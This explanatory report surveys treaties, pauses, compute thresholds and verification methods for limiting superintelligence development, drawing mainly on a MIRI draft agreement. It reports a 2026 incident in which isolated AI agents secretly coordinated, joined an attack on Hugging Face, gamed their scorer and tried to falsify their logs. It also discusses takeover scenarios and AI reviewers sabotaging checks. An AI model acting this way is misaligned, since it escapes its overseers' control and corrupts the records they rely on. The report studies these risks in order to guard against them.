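# Treaties, Pauses, Public Involvement and Security in Strategies for Managing Superintelligence Risk

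## What is the risk from superintelligence, and why might alignment research not be enough?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody had built it by December 2026, though several leading AI companies say they aim to. Many researchers, and some of the executives running those companies, think it could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The usual technical answer is alignment, making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. A growing number of people argue that alignment research will not be enough on its own. They want an international treaty against building superintelligence too early, a pause or slowdown in AI development, a public say in the decision, and protection of advanced AI systems against theft and spread.

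An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In US government use, the term now also means anything that US law already defines as AI, however modest its abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

### How companies build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Engineers at these companies run an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called model weights, until the system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The size of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations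 it took, which developers count in FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four trillion trillion operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

This way of building AI is a large part of why alignment is hard. Researchers can sometimes identify features in the weights that are associated with certain inputs or outputs. But Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, and nobody can write a goal into the weights by hand. Developers train a model towards good behaviour and then have to infer from its behaviour what goals it has learned.

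They are also handing more of the work to AI. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do the same, with less and less human input. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make a small AI training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

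Models were still weak at choosing what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. Its best model beat the human choice 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. At moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic concluded that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come before most institutions were ready for it. Three months later, the company's chief executive was more alarmed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

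### What could go wrong

Scher and colleagues rank loss of control as the gravest danger because they think humanity could probably survive the others. In this scenario, an AI system stops being a passive tool and becomes capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. It could then cause human extinction deliberately, for instance to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

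The other risks are also serious. Criminals or terrorists could use advanced AI for large cyberattacks or new biological weapons. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thought such misuse had become more tangible because Anthropic had just described attempts by users in unnamed countries to get Claude's help with research that could aid in making bioweapons. AI could also lead to war, since a state has a reason to strike first if another state's AI threatens to neutralise its deterrent. And a government or company that controls AI good enough for mass surveillance, propaganda and policing could gather more power than earlier rulers could.

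In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, once AI can outperform humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year, and Amodei has said 10 to 25%. These estimates are opinions, and there are no past cases to check them against. Scher and colleagues, who collected them, argue that regulators of nuclear power already demand strict precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters. That is a good reason to take a 10% estimate seriously, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is right.

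### Why alignment might not be enough

The case against relying on alignment research alone rests on four premises, and they do not stand or fall together.

One reason alignment research might not be enough is that its methods may not be ready in time. Developers have yet to solve problems that look much easier than aligning a superintelligence. People still find prompts that get models to produce what their developers tried to block, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. The harder problems may appear only in systems so capable that nobody could recover from a failure. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the time available, and Anthropic admits that it is least certain about this part of the future. Well-aligned models might discover solutions that people have missed, or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might compound as each generation builds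 the next. People might lack the tools to tell which was happening.

Optimists can also point to an experiment from April 2026, in which Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open alignment problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. AI can evidently speed up alignment research once somebody has defined success. Much of the disagreement about timing concerns problems where nobody has yet defined success well.

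The next premise is that if one company does everything right, or stops altogether, its rivals will carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a US–Chinese halt which nobody enforced elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. Anthropic says that a single lab could pause tomorrow, but that this would mostly change who is in front. The company has an interest in that conclusion, since it is a reason not to stop, but an institute that wants to halt the whole race agrees with it. So does Martin, who describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a slower pace but fears that the others would exploit its restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing at the time to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which made restraint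 even more expensive.

Theft could also undo alignment, because the results of alignment training are stored in a model's weights, which further training can change. A thief who copies an aligned model and has enough chips can train it towards other aims without repeating the vast training run that made it capable. The same is true of anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights and can't recall them. This follows from how the technology works and doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence. People can reasonably dispute how likely a theft is and how much harm a thief with limited computing power could do.

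Finally, alignment research can't settle who decides what the AI is for, or whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. Alignment, as defined above, means that an AI does what its developer or user intends. An AI that faithfully serves a dictator meets that definition, and better alignment would make it more dependable for him. Some researchers speak instead of aligning AI with human values, but someone must still decide whose values those are.

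Someone who is optimistic about alignment has to reject only the premise about timing, and can accept a weaker form of the premise about competition. If good alignment methods turn out to be cheap and public, even careless companies have selfish reasons to adopt them, because nobody profits from a system they cannot control. Competition is then dangerous only to the extent that safety slows development or reduces performance. The concerns about theft and about who decides remain even if alignment is completely solved. They may become more pressing, since an AI that does exactly what its holder wants is more valuable to steal and more useful for ruling others. Scher and colleagues therefore expect some support for a halt from people who do not worry about misalignment at all.

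Accepting all four premises also doesn't commit anyone to a treaty or a pause. Anthropic thinks more time would probably be good for the world, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

### How the four measures came together

Each premise suggests its own remedy. A pause would address the shortage of time, a treaty would bind rivals, security would guard against theft, and some form of public involvement would address the question of who decides. For years, public warnings stopped short of proposing such a programme. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no specific measures against it.

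On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, released a more demanding text. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

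The signatories drew as much attention as the text. They included Bengio and two other leading AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures within weeks, and a later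 total was 71,390.

Under these two conditions, technical progress alone could not lift the ban. Even if every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would stay until the public also accepted it. The Statement leaves open who would judge the consensus, how public buy-in would be measured, and who would enforce the ban. That vagueness probably helped hold such a coalition together. Russell, for example, said the Statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. A month later, Scher and colleagues built on the Statement by working out what an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence might look like, with limits on the spread of AI chips as well as on training and research.

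In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, when AI agents that it had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. In their recorded reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment, but they joined it anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, though in the cases METR saw they were trying to deceive the scorer, not a person.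 The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, used AI tools that were often unreliable to read the transcripts, and did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The incident is therefore weak evidence about a takeover, but strong evidence that a leading developer could lose control of its own agents. It changed the debate because people now had a real case of this to argue from instead of hypothetical ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot". Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet.

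The incident prompted action from people who had not backed the Statement's programme. A week after OpenAI disclosed its part, senior staff of rival companies, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs and tightened access to its model weights. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign by online video creators, began collecting signatures for "a global slowdown through international agreements" to present to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

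The Statement's signatories want a ban that stays in place until its two conditions hold, but Amodei wants companies to keep training models, only more slowly. He says that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

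## What would an international treaty forbid?

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition but doesn't specify what people would have to stop doing. Scher and colleagues tried to specify this in a draft agreement of fifteen articles, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They describe many of the agreement's numbers as guesses.

The draft treaty forbids steps towards superintelligence, such as very large training runs and unmonitored stocks of AI chips, because nobody can safely test whether a system is superintelligent. Article II defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so a government that waited for proof that a system met this definition would have waited too long. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build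 superintelligence.

The United States and China would run the agreement together as the only initial members of an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency the head of that body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Scher and colleagues expect these two countries to bring in nearly all the others through their political influence and their lead in AI. Access to AI chips would be another reason to join, since members could not sell them to outsiders without special permission.

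*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, uses much of the same text as the two-country version but shares power more widely. It would create an international agency with a fifteen-seat council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. A majority of the council could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre even if that country's government objected. The two-country version appears to let either government block such an inspection. That probably makes it easier for the United States and China to sign, but other countries would probably trust it less.

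### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate the compute in advance, and for language models the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

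Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that it is trained on. The formula multiplies by six because training uses each weight in about six operations per token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) are for making a prediction, and about four are for calculating how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues report for the model.

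The time needed to perform 10²⁴ operations depends on the number and speed of the chips. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of the H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing power. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would need only about seven hours. A government would be very unlikely to notice a forbidden run from outside and stop it in that time, which is a strong reason to require approval beforehand.

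Article II sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| New model, above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that many existing models already exceed. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin for error, since nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* puts the number trained with more than ten times that compute, 10²⁵ FLOP, at about 30 as of 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. Many of the models above the limit are open-weight and can't be withdrawn, so the draft would let people keep using them but forbid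 retraining them on a large scale.

A developer planning a run in the monitored band would first hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on-site, would each have to check that the run used only techniques on an approved list and then approve it in writing. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a halt if it saw worrying abilities.

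Such a treaty would cover quite small projects. Sixteen H100s are about what a well-funded university lab has, and under optimistic assumptions they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. An American lab that wanted to train a model for two weeks would need a Chinese official's signature, and vice versa.

### Chips, research and what stays legal

Limits on training are hard to enforce if people can hide the hardware, so within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities where inspectors could monitor its use. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

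Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Someone using an undeclared cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. To prevent people from evading the rule by splitting up a large cluster, the draft also treats chips in separate places as one cluster if fast links connect them or if they work on the same job.

The treaty would control new chips starting at the factory. Production would have to stop wherever inspectors could not track it. The Council could also cap yearly output to keep any country from stockpiling chips for a breakout, a secret or sudden advance past the agreed limits. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but buying the machines that make chips would require the Council's unanimous approval. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build a chip industry with imported equipment, and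 then leave.

The draft also restricts research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. Officials would classify such work as "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, or "banned" research, which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish.

People could still use the AI models that exist today. Researchers could work on applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, provided that the work did not advance general abilities. The technical body could exempt medical AI, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations from the training limits, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. The boundary between work on applications and work on general abilities may be hard to enforce, because a better way to train a model on medical scans may also be a better way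 to train models in general.

### Would better algorithms defeat the threshold?

A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, in about two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today. The same trend has already loosened their own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which they set with the models of August 2025 in mind. By December 2026, a run at that limit would match one that used more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used.

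Governments could lower the threshold to compensate, but only for a while. To hold ability constant, the largest unmonitored cluster would also have to shrink to a third of its size each year. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below one H100 in under three years. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so after roughly four years inspectors would need to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

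They argue that an agreement has to restrict research as well as compute. If both drive progress, limiting only one allows progress to continue through the other.

The reasoning is sound, and the restriction would not have to be perfect. If it cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.3-fold, a tenfold fall in the compute needed would take almost nine years instead of two.

Progress can also jump well above the average rate. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, and another discovery like it could come with little warning. A different approach to AI might also need far fewer chips, in which case controlling chips would achieve little.

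A larger gap has opened since Scher and colleagues wrote. They focused on the training of new models because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much to advance AI research. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, an agreement would also have to control how people used it, which would be more invasive. Anthropic's 2026 figures on how much of its code Claude writes suggest that AI has reached this point or is close to it. The draft's ban on research would presumably cover research done by AI, but inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from ordinary programming among a huge number of tasks running in legal data centres. Their answer to the objection is therefore much harder to carry out, though it still holds in principle.

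In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Miotti therefore argues for acting quickly. These advances are also a reason to doubt that a treaty limiting only compute would last.

### What the drafts borrow from arms control

Scher and colleagues cite historical precedents throughout, but caution that a precedent shows that countries can agree to a measure, not that it will work on AI. Their numerical cap resembles the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have.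 The START treaty of 1991 also did this, requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each.

The comparison with the test ban fails in an important way. For the reasons above, the meaning of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit changes over time, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974.

The draft's opening commitments follow the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members. People generally credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. The world has lived with those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it could not live with even one superintelligence built too early, so their treaty would have to work far better than the NPT. It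 would also restrict the leading powers more than the NPT, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, because it would stop the leaders in AI first.

Miotti also points out that people once dismissed nuclear non-proliferation as unrealistic, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970, so it can't explain the first 25 years of that period, and the fear of retaliation surely explains much of the rest.

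The drafts take short-notice inspections and the duty to declare sensitive sites from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Countries have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the convention and have verifiably destroyed most of them. The wider version also models its agency's structure on the body that implements the convention, with a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat. This approach suits chips less well. A chemical weapons plant has little other use, but the same AI chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty could look for missiles by weighing vehicles leaving a factory and X-raying some of them, but no inspector can tell what a chip is computing by looking at it.

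The protocol on blinding laser weapons is a precedent for forbidding a technology before anyone fields it. It bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. That ban depends on the designer's purpose, but a company could build superintelligence without meaning to, so Article I of the draft also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it.

Scher and colleagues base their limits on research on the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would face the same constitutional challenge, and knowledge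 of AI methods is already spread across private companies.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates membership of any treaty. It is not a party to the NPT, yet it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest the same approach for chips.

### The costs its authors admit

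Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would have drawbacks. People would miss out on the benefits of more capable AI, and AI companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could leak sensitive information. The United States would give up its technological lead, which they put at about six months. They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and accept that these might have to be fairly broad within AI.

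They also admit that governments could abuse a system that concentrates AI hardware, monitors training and tracks researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. That argument carries weight if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live under the controls for a long time to prevent something that was not about to happen.

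Another drawback is that the draft lets countries keep their chips, so a government that decided to break the agreement could start training quickly. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries much longer to respond, but the world would lose the AI services it already has. Scher and colleagues chose to rely on monitoring instead, and they concede that they may not have struck the best balance.

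The agreement could also collapse under suspicion. A leader who believed a secret project was close to success might decide it was safer to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence first. The authors see no way to rule this out.

### Other designs

In November 2023, before the MIRI draft, Miotti and Akash Wasil published a proposed treaty whose main provision was a global compute cap, a ban on developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute. It also called for emergency plans and for negotiations on an international agency to enforce the cap. The combination of a numerical limit and an agency to enforce it comes from nuclear arms control. The proposal is now mostly of historical interest, but the MIRI draft retains its central idea of a cap, alongside controls on chips and research.

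The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, wants to slow AI down without freezing it. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a strategy called Plan A. It presents the plan as a story in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

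Plan A's central prohibition is a verified ban on "runaway intelligence explosions", a process in which recursive self-improvement gets out of hand, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo. AI would keep improving during a cautious decade of alignment work. Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that economic output might still double every year. If that forecast is even roughly right, countries would sacrifice far less under Plan A than under the MIRI draft.

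Plan A resembles in form the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which two rivals accepted limits that each could check, but it would probably be harder to enforce. Those treaties mostly limited things that inspectors could count, such as missiles and warheads. Under Plan A, inspectors would have to distinguish acceptable AI research from runaway research. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to detect the training of a new model than to tell whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

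Amodei proposes a range of possible agreements instead of a single treaty. They start with narrow bans, followed by shared testing, a limit on the speed of AI progress, and finally a full pause. Governments could go as far along this range as they could agree on and verify. Amodei models checks inside companies on banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

The speed limit has no close counterpart in the arms treaties above, which ban weapons or cap their number and size. Countries would have to agree on how to measure an AI's abilities and how fast those abilities may grow. If they measured compute instead because it is easier, better algorithms would loosen the limit each year, as they would a fixed threshold.

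The more modest commitments are less controversial, and MIRI also expects governments to start with them. In its suggested path, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits on training. Going step by step risks a dangerous delay, since AI chips will keep spreading and models will keep improving during negotiations.

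Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported in December that Amodei supports a pause only if it is a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. Scher and colleagues also want China included from the start, but they would stop frontier training as soon as an agreement allowed, while Amodei would let it continue at a slower pace until a freeze could be verified.

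## How could compliance be checked and enforced?

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Neither the United States nor China would stop frontier training on the other's word, so the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues gives both governments several overlapping ways to look for cheating. Most of these start with chips, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised processors that are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. Research is much harder to monitor because a discovery may take only a few machines. The draft's estimates of what would work date from November 2025 and come from an institute that wants such a treaty.

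### Tracking chips from the factory

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably makes most AI chips in only two or three plants. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow each new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and sale until it reached a declared data centre. Each country would keep a register of its larger clusters, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. Countries would also give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

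This would detect a factory that made more chips than it reported, or a shipment that never arrived. Governments could start today, because the work is mostly putting inspectors into known factories. China's growing domestic chip industry would need the same monitoring.

Chips sold before tracking began are a bigger gap. Investigators could trace many of them through several years of sales records, but smugglers don't keep honest records. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 to 1 million H100s had probably already reached China illegally. Even 100,000 chips, gathered in one place, would fill a very large secret data centre. Manufacturers could release software that makes chips report their location, but owners could decline to install it, and a capable state could probably defeat it.

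### Finding undeclared data centres

An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat. A government might try to hide a data centre this size inside an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant, which need similar power lines, so inspectors would have to visit those too. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites would detect the digging.

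Smaller sites are harder to find:

| Size of cluster (H100s) | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering it | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

The training times assume very efficient use of the chips at low numerical precision, which is why 1,000 chips need 12 days here instead of 29. For most cluster sizes, the target date falls around when a cluster could finish a banned run. But the targets don't match the treaty's 120-day deadline. The search for the smallest clusters would continue for two years, so many countries would probably miss the deadline without meaning to cheat, which would make deliberate cheating harder to recognise.

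A site with about 1,000 chips is probably the most worrying, since satellites might miss it and it could complete a banned run in under two weeks. Investigators would look for such a site using sales records and information from people such as server vendors, cooling technicians and employees willing to report their own government.

If evidence pointed to a site, a member could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval, and officials could meanwhile watch it and search anyone leaving. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year, by inspectors both sides had accepted. A day is probably too short to remove thousands of chips unseen, but long enough to erase what they were computing. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can already request inspections that the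 host country can't refuse, but Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no member has ever done so. Countries are evidently willing to agree to challenge inspections, but nobody knows whether they would demand one from a rival in a crisis.

### Inspecting declared sites and checking what chips compute

Counting the chips in a declared data centre is the easiest compliance check. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Inspectors at AI data centres could use similar equipment and stay on site permanently. They would notice if chips disappeared or extra ones arrived, but cameras can't show what the chips are computing.

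Scher and colleagues would combine several methods to check how chips are being used. Inspectors could measure each site's power use, heat and network traffic, which give some clues about the work. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one (inference), so slow cables would let a company serve its users but not train anything large. Operators would also declare what their chips had been doing, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched.

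Better methods would rely on chips that report how they are being used or that officials can switch off remotely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could resist a competent state cheating in secret. Weaker versions might be ready in months. Until the stronger versions exist, inspectors would have to stay on site, and the draft requires countries to turn off any AI hardware whose use inspectors can't verify. If a new training method defeated the checks, governments would have to choose between shutting down popular AI services and letting them run without being able to verify compliance.

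Catching forbidden research done with an existing model is harder. Many AI companies already run automated filters over their users' requests, for instance to catch attempts to build biological weapons. Scher thinks extending these filters to AI research would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that they cover everything would be very difficult. Users might also disguise their work to get past them. Another option is to lock chips to run only approved models. The nearest precedent is the copy protection on films and music, which people have repeatedly broken.

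### Detecting forbidden research

Scher's paper, published in June 2026, lists 28 ways to check whether a country is keeping to limits on AI research. Eight are for uncovering secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for monitoring known chips, and three for stopping the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. Five of the 28, such as public warnings from national leaders, make cheating less likely but don't detect it. The paper takes no position on which research governments should forbid.

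Chip controls leave a large gap because they don't cover research on small clusters. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, that examined the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a lab could obey every rule about chips and still make important discoveries. Scher knows of no way to find all the clusters of that size.

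A method discovered on eight chips may not improve a frontier model, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers need big clusters to find out which are worth pursuing. Scher therefore recommends that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored chips for undeclared methods. A secret lab could then invent a new method, but couldn't use it on the world's largest clusters without being detected. It could still use the method in a secret data centre, and Scher considers such data centres the hardest problem of all.

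Governments could also interview the most relevant researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Most researchers would probably obey a ban anyway. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

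Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary spying are the best ways to find secret projects, and governments could use both today. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Two other methods are weaker. The CIA requires all its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these tests are reliable. Organisations could also have at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that nobody was doing forbidden research, which would be cheap but wouldn't stop a competent cheat.

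For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read all their code and experiment records and flag anything that looked like forbidden research. This method needs more development, because inspectors would have to be sure that the review took place every time, that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI, and that the AI was not sabotaging the review. Outside testers could also look for models that had improved more than the rules should allow. An unexplained jump would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a breach, partly because models increasingly recognise tests.

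The growing use of AI in research could make several of these methods obsolete. A secret project needs both experts and chips as long as people do most of the research, but once AI can do it, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Such a project would have few people who could be interviewed or blow the whistle, which would weaken the methods that Scher rates most highly for detecting secret projects. However, intensive surveillance of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than surveillance of people.

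Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify limits on research, and warns that governments could use some of the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. A secure channel for whistleblowers carries little of that risk, but search warrants, monitoring software on researchers' computers and sting operations carry much more. A treaty that relied on those three methods would need strong courts, which some countries may not have.

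### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

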